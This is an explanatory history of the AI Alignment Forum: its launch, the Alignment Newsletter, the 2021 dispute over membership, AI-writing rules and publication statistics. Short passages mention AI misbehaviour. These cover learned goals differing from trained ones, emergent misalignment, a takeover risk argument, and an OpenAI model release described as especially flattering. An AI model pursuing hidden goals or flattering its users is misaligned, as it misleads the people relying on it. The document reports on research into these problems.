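# The AI Alignment Forum: its development and its role in alignment research, 2019 to 2026

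## Launch, posting rules and the Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

The AI Alignment Forum is a public website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what people want. Anyone can read it, but only vetted members can post freely. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, a larger forum about rationality and AI where anybody can write. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, builds and runs both sites.

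Alignment was a small field when the forum opened in 2018. Many of its ideas came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mostly on mathematical theory, and from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Newcomers more or less had to talk to these people to learn what they thought. In a fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Lightcone estimated that learning the field from public material in 2017 took over 200 hours, if it was possible at all. Lightcone, which had set out to fix this problem, based the estimate on impression rather than measurement.

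### From a mailing list to a public forum

The Alignment Forum's predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, replaced a mailing list around 2015. At first only a few veterans of the list could write on it, and new members needed an invitation from the administrators. The administrators then planned to let outsiders sign in with a Facebook account and submit links to material on other sites. Members would see each link immediately, and the public would see it once two members had liked it. Outsiders who submitted several good pieces of their own would get an invitation. The founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, advised on the scheme.

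The subject matter was also narrow, essentially MIRI's research agenda of decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty and similar topics. Machine learning news was off-topic unless someone could tie it to that agenda. By 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams working on machine learning, so a forum with this scope left out a good part of the field.

Four people from the LessWrong team, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, built the replacement. The beta version was announced on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October, according to the entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

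At launch, the founders explained why they had built a website rather than a journal. They argued that alignment needed a way to coordinate a large number of researchers across many organisations who took very different approaches. Two decades earlier, they said, they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but a forum could now help the field form its standards through "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". This kind of review depends on qualified readers commenting without an editor asking them to, and researchers have since disagreed over whether a forum can do what a journal does.

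The founders also made the more modest argument that no existing site suited a conversation among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field. Alignment writing already appeared on several sites, including the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano's blog and LessWrong. Where discussion did take place, writers could not tell what their readers already knew. The founders' rule of thumb for the new site was that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop was worth posting.

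Before the launch, the founders surveyed the people they had invited to the beta, and 34 replied. The survey asked how often they would want to see each kind of content, assuming one post a day, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical work scored 4.4, new machine-learning work 4.2 and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Posts that explained or summarised existing research scored lower, at 3.7, although the founders also wanted the site to bring newcomers into the field. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive scored 2.2. Respondents' predictions of their own activity added up to about one post and three comments a day.

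The team launched the site with three sequences, which are series of posts meant to be read in order. A new post came out roughly every day for the first six to eight weeks.

- In *Embedded Agency*, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI asked how to describe an agent that is itself a part of the world it reasons about, and so cannot hold a complete model of that world.
- *Value Learning*, by Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether a machine could work out what people want from what they do.
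- Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* set out a training scheme in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, and developers then train the next system on those answers.

### How a post reached the forum

In 2019, someone who was not a member of the Alignment Forum could publish a post about alignment on LessWrong, where it appeared immediately. A member could then suggest promoting it to the Alignment Forum, which would make it appear on both sites. One of eight people with the power to promote posts made the decision, usually an administrator with the username Vaniver, who had the final say. The launch announcement had given every member this power, but by late 2019 most members could only suggest posts.

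Comments moved to the Alignment Forum more easily. A non-member's comment on a forum post stayed on LessWrong until a member promoted it or replied to it from the Alignment Forum. Such a reply moved the comment automatically.

After her post was promoted, the student kept control of its text and could reply to members in the comments. She also began to earn Alignment Forum karma, a reputation score separate from her LessWrong karma, and could use it to vote on forum content. But she was still not a member, and her next post would also start on LessWrong.

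When a member published a post on the Alignment Forum, the software crossposted it to LessWrong, where the general public could comment. The two sites share accounts, so nobody had to register twice. The Alignment Forum's content is therefore a subset of LessWrong's, made up of posts that members wrote or that someone approved.

Authors outside the membership had little say in which of their posts were promoted to the Alignment Forum. In October 2019 one of them complained that the choice of his posts looked haphazard. The moderators had promoted his comparison of decision theories but not a post on deliberation and two questions to other researchers, all of which he thought more relevant. He asked for an explanation of the selection process or some control over it. Otherwise, he wanted all his promoted work removed from the Forum, because he thought visitors to his profile there would get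 the wrong idea of his work.

His main difficulty was that, when he heard nothing, he could not tell whether every moderator had read a post and judged it unsuitable or nobody had looked at it. The forum's reply was that the second was more likely, and one person with promotion powers admitted to using them "pretty haphazardly". Non-members did not get a proper place to submit work until the review queue was introduced in August 2021.

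### The Alignment Newsletter

Nobody could read everything in the field, and Shah had begun summarising papers for other researchers before the forum existed. At a CHAI seminar, someone proposed that the researchers take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah was already collecting and summarising papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it for everybody. He tested the format within CHAI for just under two months. On 9 April 2018, he sent the first public issue of the Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test recipient. A week later, after he had announced it, the newsletter had 141 subscribers.

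Each entry summarized a paper or post and named the person who wrote the summary. That person's opinion followed under a separate label. Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature. He reasoned that people write papers about ideas they believe in, so readers from other parts of the field benefit from the view of someone who did not do the work. However, he held back from strong criticism in the newsletter and raised his sharper disagreements on the Alignment Forum or in private conversation.

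Shah kept every summary in a spreadsheet sorted by topic, and a script generated each issue of the newsletter from it. He told readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet and also happened to send out a weekly list of changes. He used the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a week to recall what he had thought of a paper or to compile a literature review.

Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, a fair example from 2020, highlighted John Wentworth's forum post "Alignment as Translation". Wentworth argued that as AI systems come to know nearly everything, the bottleneck becomes telling them what to do, because people and machines may use quite different concepts. He therefore saw the central problem of alignment as translating between the two without losing meaning. Shah summarised the post in two paragraphs and added that he liked the view but doubted that translation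 was the central problem. He wrote that if bad translation were the main danger, an off switch or an undo button would be a promising remedy, but that this remedy fails because the AI is optimising for something.

The issue also covered a competition to train agents to find a diamond in Minecraft. No team succeeded, though one got as far as an iron pickaxe. A contributor, Zach, summarised a paper on imitation learning and noted that it included no test of which parts of its method accounted for the results. Shah also covered a set of interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI, and told readers that he was one of those interviewed.

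The newsletter gave only a title and a link for a post by Jessica Taylor on logical counterfactuals. The post belonged to agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical line of work. Shah had admitted the year before that he often left out good work of this kind because he found it hard to understand, so the newsletter covered little of the branch of the field that the forum had grown out of.

Shah crossposted the issues to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and collected them in order in the LessWrong sequence *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). Issue 61, on AI policy and governance, lacks the mark that LessWrong puts on posts shared with the Alignment Forum. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded an audio version, and Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin.

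#### Was it worth the time?

By April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and a little over half of them opened a typical issue. This puzzled Shah, who estimated that the field's technical and policy researchers would account for only 100 to 200 subscribers. He wrote for the technical researchers and did not explain his jargon. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. The sample included six researchers with no public interest in AI risk, four people from the existential risk community, three students, and five people he could not easily find. For almost everyone he did not already know, he could not work out why they had signed up.

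He was no surer about the benefit. Each issue took about 15 hours of his time, even with Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks now writing some of the summaries. Over the year that came to 700 or 800 hours, roughly half of which he would otherwise have spent on something else. He hoped the newsletter would lead each researcher to follow a wider range of work. Thanks from people in the field suggested that he was succeeding, but comments on the content came only once every three or four weeks. About half of the 173 issues have no comments on LessWrong, though issue 80, on whether AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, has 95. One reader suggested that people rarely commented because most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment, and those who did see it might not care about the particular paper.

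Shah concluded that the newsletter was probably worth producing, but he saw a real chance that he would conclude the opposite if he understood its readers better. He also considered whether having nearly every researcher read the same opinion each week could do harm, by letting a mistaken belief spread because everyone else seemed to hold it. He was not very worried, because he had long disagreed with the view of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and had not noticeably displaced it.

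Volume was the more pressing problem. The amount Shah wanted to cover had grown a lot in the first year, especially after the Alignment Forum opened, and he did not expect to keep up. During the summer of 2019 he published only every two weeks. He then took on help, and the newsletter returned to a weekly schedule. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes a team of eight active summarisers, optional pay for everyone, a formal application process, and Georg Arndt in charge of publishing.

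In his *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* of April 2021, Shah reported that the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, but that more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote them only occasionally. He did not replace them, because the newsletter had changed. Early summaries had mostly helped people decide whether to read a paper, while later ones explained the main idea well enough to make reading the paper unnecessary, and some issues covered a single topic at length. As a result, he covered fewer items, and he chose them partly by how well they fitted his own view of alignment, which had settled by then.

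Shah acknowledged that this made the newsletter a worse overview of the field, and that other researchers would have picked quite different papers. He warned readers not to treat inclusion as a judgement on anyone's work, since he was often wrong about importance even by his own standards. When a paper had not impressed him, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. He was as uncertain about the newsletter's impact as he had been two years earlier. Anyone could in principle respond to anything on the forum, but its digest reflected one person's judgement.

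#### The last issues and what came after

Subscriptions still rose slowly, to more than 2,600 by March 2022 according to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment Newsletter*. By then the issues had stopped. On 5 July 2022, after a gap of some months, Shah sent issue 172 with an apology, saying he had been busy and also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to start again but would not promise a weekly schedule. The issue was mostly a backlog of job advertisements and prizes whose deadlines had not yet passed.

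The last issue, number 173, is dated 21 July 2022 on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. It kept the usual format and mainly covered Gopher and Chinchilla, two language models from DeepMind, where Shah now worked. Chinchilla was smaller but outperformed Gopher because DeepMind had trained it on four times as much data. Shah discussed what this meant for forecasts of advanced AI.

No later publication did everything the Alignment Newsletter had done. Multicore and Shah's tag page *Newsletters* on the Alignment Forum lists some later efforts, including the ML Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks wrote with a colleague, and a series of paper roundups by Quintin Pope. In 2023 the research group Apart was sending out a weekly digest of safety research. That year a LessWrong commenter complained that alignment newsletters never seem to last and proposed that LessWrong hire someone part-time to write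 one, arguing that the job hardly required a researcher of Shah's ability. Another commenter disagreed, saying that summarising well is very hard and that having something worthwhile to say about each paper is harder. The record so far supports the second view, since Shah had money, volunteers and a working system but still wrote most of the newsletter himself until he tired of it.

### Learning the field from the forum

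The newsletter was mainly for people already doing research. The founders had wanted the forum to serve beginners as well, and hoped the launch sequences would become a major way for people to enter the field.

Lightcone thinks this largely worked. It says a person in 2020 could get a workable grounding from 20 or 30 hours with the best posts, and it cites Shah, who wrote that year that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Lightcone used the remark in its fundraising appeals in 2024 and 2025, but it is less flattering than that use suggests. Shah gave only three out of ten even though he had good reason to be generous, having written one of the launch sequences and helped decide which posts got onto the forum.

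Lightcone collected more specific testimony from researchers for another appeal, Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Shah wrote that *Embedded Agency* had finally given him some understanding of what MIRI's theorists were doing. Evan Hubinger, later a team leader at Anthropic, recalled that he first understood Christiano's research agenda as a whole from a set of questions and answers by Alex Zhu, and that this helped lead him to work on it. Both accounts are good evidence that forum writing could replace a private conversation, at least for readers who already had most of the background.

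Complete beginners had a harder time. An organiser of the course AI Safety Fundamentals later recalled, with some exasperation, that the usual advice to them in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum. A person new to the subject could not tell which posts to read first. The forum's sequences did have an order, but that was not enough. A survey asked professionals and newcomers which resources had helped them. One person who was trying to move into the field, and was already concentrating on the course, noted from the results that respondents did not rate *Embedded Agency* as very useful, although the forum presented it as an introduction.

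## The 2021 dispute over who may post, and the rules since

Researchers as well as beginners had trouble joining the Alignment Forum. In 2020 Peter Hase was partway through a doctorate in interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs. He applied for membership through the forum's website so that he could post and comment. He received no reply, either to that application or to a second one that year with more detail about his research.

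By then Hase was writing a survey of interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member. In December Shen messaged a moderator he knew. The moderator suggested publishing the survey on LessWrong so that the team could promote it from there, but the two declined because Shen could post it himself. Hase's third application also went unanswered. A week before publication Shen asked once more, and Hase only then learned that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong, after which the team might eventually invite them.

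Hase and Shen's *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* appeared on the forum on 9 April 2021. In a draft entry for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called it great and recommended reading all of it. Hase had co-written the survey but could not reply to comments on it, so Shen answered readers and corrected the typos.

A week or two later Shen asked whether the survey had changed anything. A moderator replied that the team would not make Hase a member and that his posts would get as much attention on LessWrong. It then turned out that nobody on the team was responsible for admitting members. The moderator promised to raise the matter, but soon wrote that he was too busy for a few weeks and that they should try someone else. Hase instead made the complaint public in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

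### Hase's objections and the administrators' reply

Hase accepted a high standard for posting, but he complained that outsiders had had no working way to meet it for more than six months, and that the moderators seemed not to mind because LessWrong existed. He thought the forum was losing people who would have contributed usefully.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, apologised and replied at length. He wrote that almost all the researchers the team had talked to before the launch said they would not take part in an open online forum because the quality of such forums was so low. For them, the filter was most of the appeal. He also denied that it kept anyone out of the conversation, since non-members could comment on LessWrong and good, relevant comments usually reached the Alignment Forum within a day. Hase had been unable to reply under his own survey because of a bug that let a post's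 main author answer comments but not a co-author. Habryka promised to fix it that week.

He also thought Hase had misunderstood membership. He compared members to a journal's editors rather than its authors, because they can promote other people's work, and pointed out that most people with posts on the forum were not members. The team did not reply to people who filled in the application form, but kept their details for its next round of invitations. Hase called this a huge shift in how he understood the site and asked the team to put it on the website.

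The comparison with editors is a good reason to be careful about who can promote posts, but a weaker reason to withhold the right to comment, which the forum had bundled with promotion. Most members rarely promoted anything. One wrote that they had occasionally promoted a comment but never someone else's post, and was surprised that Habryka thought of members as curators. Habryka agreed that a few people did almost all of the promoting.

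Hase worried that many academics already regarded long-term AI safety as a fringe concern. Candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks because they expected it to lose them the offer. He predicted that other researchers would react badly to hearing that they could post on the field's main forum only by writing on a rationality site and hoping for promotion. Habryka was not very worried, because most academic discussion happens in closed venues and the forum had made the field's discussion far more public than discussion in almost any academic subject he could think of.

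Hase was also bothered by the connection with LessWrong itself. He could not see what distinguished the two sites, and he had not wanted his survey to appear only on LessWrong because his academic readers would think LessWrong was a place to discuss rationality. Habryka replied that it is hard to get people to check several websites, and that many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed for lack of participants, and he thought this one would have failed too without the link. Hase found that plausible.

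He still wondered whether the forum could now manage with a separate channel for new posters, which members would look through themselves. Habryka replied that a fully separate site might still lose critical mass, but that the bigger obstacle was a lack of staff. Sharing code and data with LessWrong saved a lot of work, and his team was already swamped. He wanted a small group dedicated to the Alignment Forum and thought a drastic change was unlikely until he had one.

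Hase's last objection concerned reputation. LessWrong prominently displayed essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Hase liked but who had become a culture-war figure after *The New York Times* wrote about him. Hase feared that if the public came to associate AI safety with one cultural camp, it could become as politicised as climate change, though he said he might be too worried. Habryka had no rebuttal, but said the team had discussed this risk with people more than almost any other when it set up the forum, and had decided that the link to LessWrong was worth it.

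### What "closed" meant

Much of the argument was about whether the forum was "closed." Hase called it that because an arbitrary person had no way to become a member. By that standard, academic publishing is open, since anyone can submit a paper and, if reviewers accept it, attend the conference and join the discussion. Hase added that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his post onto the forum. Habryka answered that submitting a paper should be compared with submitting a piece of work to the forum, and that posting on LessWrong and perhaps messaging an administrator was much easier than submitting to a journal. He likened becoming a member to joining a conference committee, which he considered at least as opaque.

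Shah suggested dropping the word and asking who can read the discussion and who can write in it. He had always thought the forum made alignment research more publicly readable than academic work. After following the thread, he also thought it was more publicly writable. It had never occurred to him before that posting on LessWrong counted as submitting to the Alignment Forum, and he did not expect academics to see it that way either. Shah had helped decide which posts got in, so Hase could hardly have been expected to recognise this as a submission process when Shah had not.

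The website added to the confusion. Steven Byrnes, a member, noticed that logged-out visitors saw a comment box with a submit button. Habryka confirmed that if a non-member typed a comment and then logged in, the box and the text disappeared. One commenter objected that the pinned FAQ explained everything and that confused people should read it. A member answered that they had read plenty of posts on the forum without noticing the FAQ.

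One of the forum's designers explained that suitable members are hard to identify, so the standard for membership was bound to be high and opaque. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. The same designer conceded that this was obviously not working, and later came to think that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but did not know how to do it.

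Hase also asked whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said the team had considered it and decided it was not, at least without more highly relevant papers or very strong references. But he added that he and probably the other moderators had a blind spot about transparency research, another name for interpretability. This work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science venues than MIRI-style theory, so the moderators had missed a lot of it. He had recently come to think it more important, and said he might end up feeling "really silly" about the decision. The admission is serious because a standard that depends on the moderators' own judgement of good alignment work will tend to miss good work in areas they don't follow.

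### The review queue

Habryka at first argued against letting non-members submit directly. He estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff, and he thought rejecting work without explanation would make people angry. An author might also spend dozens of hours on a post only to have it rejected, whereas posts on LessWrong at least got votes and comments straight away. He opposed trial memberships too, because people hate losing something they have already had.

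Hase pointed out that authors were already getting no explanation. He did not see how promising them a single sentence of explanation could make them angrier, though some might complain about the policy. Habryka accepted that the existing system was worst for people like Hase, who saw little value in a LessWrong post and had even less certainty than a journal would give them. He outlined a queue in which an administrator would decide within three business days, and said he would drop it if the team could not keep up. A commenter proposed that members share the reviewing, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow. Habryka preferred to run the queue in-house for a few months first, to find out what went wrong.

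In August 2021 the forum adopted the queue for non-members' submissions and described it in its *Welcome & FAQ!*. A non-member can now write a post or comment on the Alignment Forum, and an administrator accepts or rejects it within three days. A rejected author gets at least a one-sentence explanation. The text appears on LessWrong immediately and stays there even if the forum rejects it, so the author gets feedback during the wait and the administrators can see how readers respond. If several members are already discussing a post there, the administrators will probably accept it. Someone who has already published a post or comment on LessWrong can ask the team to consider it by email or through the site's chat button.

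This gave Hase most of what he had asked for: a way to submit, a deadline and a reason. It did not address his objections to LessWrong, and in one respect it tied the two sites more closely together, because every submission now appears on LessWrong. An academic who, like Hase, dislikes publishing only on LessWrong will end up doing so if the administrators reject the submission. Habryka had foreseen the closer link but chose this design anyway, because letting authors choose between the Alignment Forum and no publication at all seemed messy to him.

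### Membership and the board

The FAQ also set out the membership rules more plainly than before. About 50 to 100 people can promote other people's work and can post and comment without review, and the team does not intend to expand the group quickly. Professional work on alignment, however good, is not enough to qualify. The team is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about what someone is doing. It advises people who want to join to publish a lot of good alignment writing on LessWrong and take part in discussions there.

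Some people have got in this way. One researcher was invited after posting a sequence on LessWrong about factored cognition, the idea of answering hard questions by splitting them into small ones. The researcher would not have written it if the two sites had been separate. Applications have occasionally worked too. An administrator once went through a batch of old ones before a writing day at a summer programme for researchers, and approved three or four people. He said people could also get in if he recognised their names from good alignment work, or if they attended an event whose participants the team thought should be members.

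Hase had warned the team against looking like an old boys' club, and those last two routes do favour people the administrators already know. He had asked for an acceptance rate or examples of successful track records, but the FAQ includes neither.

It is also badly out of date. In November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum was still displaying the 2021 text, which was written as an update for the site's approaching third birthday. It lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving, among the institutions whose researchers make up the membership. The reading list for newcomers has the same four sequences as in 2021 and nothing on interpretability. When readers complained about the list, an administrator agreed and offered to use almost any replacement paragraph that someone sent in. The estimate of 50 to 100 members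 also dates from 2021, so it doesn't show how many there are today. The queue rules are more likely to be current, since the AI Alignment Forum repeats them in the notice it shows to non-members who are about to submit something.

According to the FAQ, an independent board oversees major decisions about the forum. Its members are representatives of the main alignment organisations and some independent people. The FAQ does not name them or explain how the board chooses its members, how often it meets or what it has decided. Changing who could submit work was surely a major decision, yet Habryka worked it out with Hase in a comment thread, treating it as a matter for his own team, and did not mention a board. The board may have approved the change in private. But a researcher who thinks the administrators have treated them unfairly cannot tell from the FAQ whom to appeal to.

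### AI-written submissions

The administrators designed the queue for a small amount of work from people like Hase. In 2021 Habryka was getting one or two requests a month to promote something, and thought he could handle ten times as many. By 2025 the volume had become a problem. That December, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled over the year, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Chatbots were recommending LessWrong to hundreds or thousands of people a day as a place to talk about AI, and were helping many of them write their posts. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Lightcone attributed to the release of an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team built automatic detectors for AI text and a new moderation screen that cut the time spent on submissions by about 40%.

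LessWrong introduced its first policy on AI writing in March 2025. Established users could write with the help of AI if they added significant value, vouched for every claim and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use any AI text. The moderators later admitted that the rule about style amounted in practice to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against everyone else.

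A year later LessWrong replaced most of this with a labelling rule, which is the current policy. AI-written text must go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited the text afterwards. So must text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised. Light AI editing, code, and research done with AI but written up in the author's own words need no label. The moderators reasoned that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes, and that an author who did not write a sentence may not believe it. They also lowered the threshold at which the detector automatically rejects a post, and extended automatic rejection to established users.

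An AI agent can be a co-author, but the main author must be a person with an existing account who vouches for the result. An agent may post alone only if it has information that is not widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This exception comes from the 2025 policy and still stands.

The detector and the moderators can stop a non-member's submission to the Alignment Forum when it reaches LessWrong. The promise of immediate publication no longer holds for new users, because a moderator has to approve their first post or comment. In LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator advised new users to make the point of a post clear in about three sentences, since the team had little time for each one. An academic with no history on LessWrong therefore has to get past its moderators as well as the Alignment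 Forum's administrators.

Established researchers have also had doubts about the rules. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini turn them into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He understood the 2026 policy to mean that he would have had to label several of his most widely read posts as AI output, and he thought readers would then have skipped them as junk. He said he would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators told him that his posts were fine. The detector had scored all four of his examples at zero, and the moderators considered tidying up dictation to be light editing.

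Nanda replied that the written definition still seemed to cover what he did. He proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves, but a moderator did not trust people to judge this correctly, having seen well-regarded users get it wrong. Authors in doubt can use the chat button, which Hase had not known about in 2021, to message the team before publishing and ask for permission to leave out the label.

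## Who has used the forum and how much they have posted, 2019 to 2026

Several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on the Alignment Forum by August 2021, according to its FAQ. That is roughly 59 posts a month since the launch, and 4.5 comments per post. The forum had about twice as many posts and nearly three times as many comments as its beta users had predicted, though it also had many more people writing.

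A post can be a long mathematical argument or a link with two lines of explanation, so the number of posts is a rough measure of how much people wrote. Well over a hundred of the 2,000 were probably issues of the Alignment Newsletter. The average of 4.5 comments is also a poor guide to the typical post, because a few long threads can raise it. On LessWrong as a whole, posts average about 20 comments, but the median is four and more than a quarter have none. The forum's comment count probably also excludes some discussion of its posts, because some comments by non-members appear only on LessWrong.

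### Later counts

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) gives the best later figure, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, and counts LessWrong separately. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected the posts in the first half of 2022, as part of gathering as much alignment writing as they could find.

This number is hard to reconcile with the forum's own. If both were right, the forum would have gained only about 140 posts between August 2021 and the following spring, whereas at its earlier pace it would have gained more than 400. Yet Kirchner and colleagues found that publication on the forum was growing rapidly. The two counts most likely followed different rules about what to include, and the FAQ's figure was only approximate.

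There is no reliable public count of Alignment Forum posts for 2023 to 2026. The successor to Kirchner's collection, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models, holds 14,271 items from papers, blogs and forums, but the Alignment Forum is not among its listed sources. People who catalogue the field from its papers tend to miss the forum. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which used Anthropic's AI model to sort the literature, found papers by following references and had no good systematic way to add posts.

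Posts and comments are much easier to count on LessWrong than on the Alignment Forum. *lesswrong 260509*, an anonymous user's dataset on Hugging Face, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, from the site's beginnings to May 2026. It excludes short notes, which LessWrong calls shortform. These totals come from the dataset's description, which an AI coding tool wrote. None of the data fields listed in the description shows which posts also appeared on the Alignment Forum.

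Lightcone could presumably produce the missing figures from its own database, but its appeal on Manifund included the forum's activity in LessWrong's graphs. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone put most measures of LessWrong's activity at four to five times their 2017 level, with many peaking in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT brought in a wave of visitors. A year later, Lightcone reported that 2025 had been the busiest year yet, with almost twice as many users. LessWrong's graphs are a poor guide to the forum because much of that growth came from the general public and from AI-written submissions, which the forum's administrators are supposed to keep out.

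### Who writes, and about what

Kirchner's team also found that a small number of people had written a great many of the posts, while many others had written very few. The team then used software to group the texts by content, without giving it categories in advance. Theoretical work was mostly on the Alignment Forum, while applied work was mostly on arXiv, the repository where machine-learning researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. In a shorter account of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team described the research on foundations as insular, with few people doing it and most of the results on the forum.

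The same group had surveyed alignment researchers in March 2022 because it wanted to build AI tools for them. About half of the 22 respondents named the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for communicating research. The sample was small, and people who respond to an online call like this are more likely than others to use the forum.

The later essay *Unintentional AI safety research* cites the figure without its sample size, alongside Kirchner's study, to suggest that safety researchers may publish largely in one place. It estimates that fewer than 400 people worked full-time on AI safety research, and warns that such a small field, with its publishing and review concentrated on one forum, might come to think alike. The concern seems fair for theory but applies less to the rest of the field, which was already publishing on arXiv, where researchers with no connection to the forum could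 read the work.

### What they have used it for

Some of the field's best-known arguments first appeared on the forum. Paul Christiano had his own alignment blog, but he published "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) only on the Alignment Forum. In it he argued that AI could go badly wrong without a sudden takeover, as society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure.

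Evan Hubinger and several co-authors published "Risks from Learned Optimization" in 2019 as both a paper and a forum sequence. They argued that training a system towards one goal can produce a system that pursues a different goal, which researchers now call the inner alignment problem. Rohin Shah credited the work with ending a period of relative public silence on the problem. In August 2020 Rafael Harth, an independent writer, published a much simpler explanation of the work, subtitled "Explain like I'm 12 Edition". David Manheim, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, found it a useful alternative for people who were not ready for the original.

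Research groups have also debated each other on the forum. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month with a post on where he agreed and disagreed. In August Victoria Krakovna posted the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on Yudkowsky's arguments.

Researchers sometimes posted results there before writing a paper. In August 2022 Neel Nanda posted an analysis of grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. The analysis examined the workings of a small network to see how this happens. The paper followed in January 2023. *Unintentional AI safety research* counts the work among the promising results in interpretability but cites the paper and not the post, so measuring the forum's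 influence by citations would miss cases like this.

New organisations used the forum to introduce themselves. The start-up Conjecture did so in the spring of 2022, and that November it published a review of its first eight months there. Posts by unaffiliated writers could also score highly. In "Simulators", one of the highest-scoring posts of 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model is better understood as something that simulates characters than as an agent with goals.

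### MATS scholars

A LessWrong post has been an early publication for many people entering the field. The best evidence is a 2024 survey by MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It covered people who had taken part in the programme's first four rounds, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 68% had published alignment research during the programme or since. A LessWrong post was the most common kind of publication, at 45%.

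That figure covers all LessWrong posts, only some of which will have reached the Alignment Forum. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and those with publications may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. They evidently needed time, mentors or encouragement as well as a place to post.

A later review followed 36 scholars who stayed on from April to July 2024. MATS found that about 75% of them had published papers, posts on either site or computer code. It also gave a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work. In the summary, this is a share of the scholars who had published, which would make it about 43% of all the scholars, but in the main text it is a share of all of them.

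Either figure is high for people so new to research, but the two groups are too different to show that MATS scholars had moved from posts to papers. The fifth round of the programme, which Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, had 63 scholars. Fifty applied to stay on, and MATS accepted 36 based on their research plans, mentors' support and success in finding funding. Those 36 had four more months to finish their work, which most scholars do not manage in the main ten-week programme.

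It is clearer that MATS itself was pushing scholars to write papers. Its research managers helped with conference submissions, and the deadlines for two machine-learning events fell within the four months. In its review, MATS recommended doing more of this, including planning projects around such deadlines.

Scholars had their own reasons to want this. More than 60% of respondents to a survey at the end of the extension worried that they might lack the technical background, including credible research experience, for the jobs they wanted. One of the earlier alumni said that a workshop paper written at MATS and the skills learned there had led directly to a job in alignment. Another planned to avoid projects where you write something up, "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion". This person wanted to build on other people's work and have others build on theirs,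 which is what the forum's founders had hoped discussion there would achieve.

### Laboratories and their own sites

The large AI companies have never depended on the forum to publish. OpenAI and DeepMind already had blogs when it opened, and in 2021 Anthropic's interpretability researchers started publishing on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The Hugging Face collection includes material from all of these. A LessWrong user who asked *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment progress?* listed options including the blogs of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and two Discord servers, but thought that following the right people on Twitter was probably the best option.

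Laboratory teams have used the forum to explain their work to other alignment researchers. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's safety researchers posted a summary of their recent work. Such posts help readers understand what a team is doing and why, even if the results are already available elsewhere.

By 2025 much of the discussion on LessWrong was about work published elsewhere. Lightcone Infrastructure gave the example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in many others. Lightcone said the laboratories' high-profile research releases had prompted a lot of discussion of the subject on the site.

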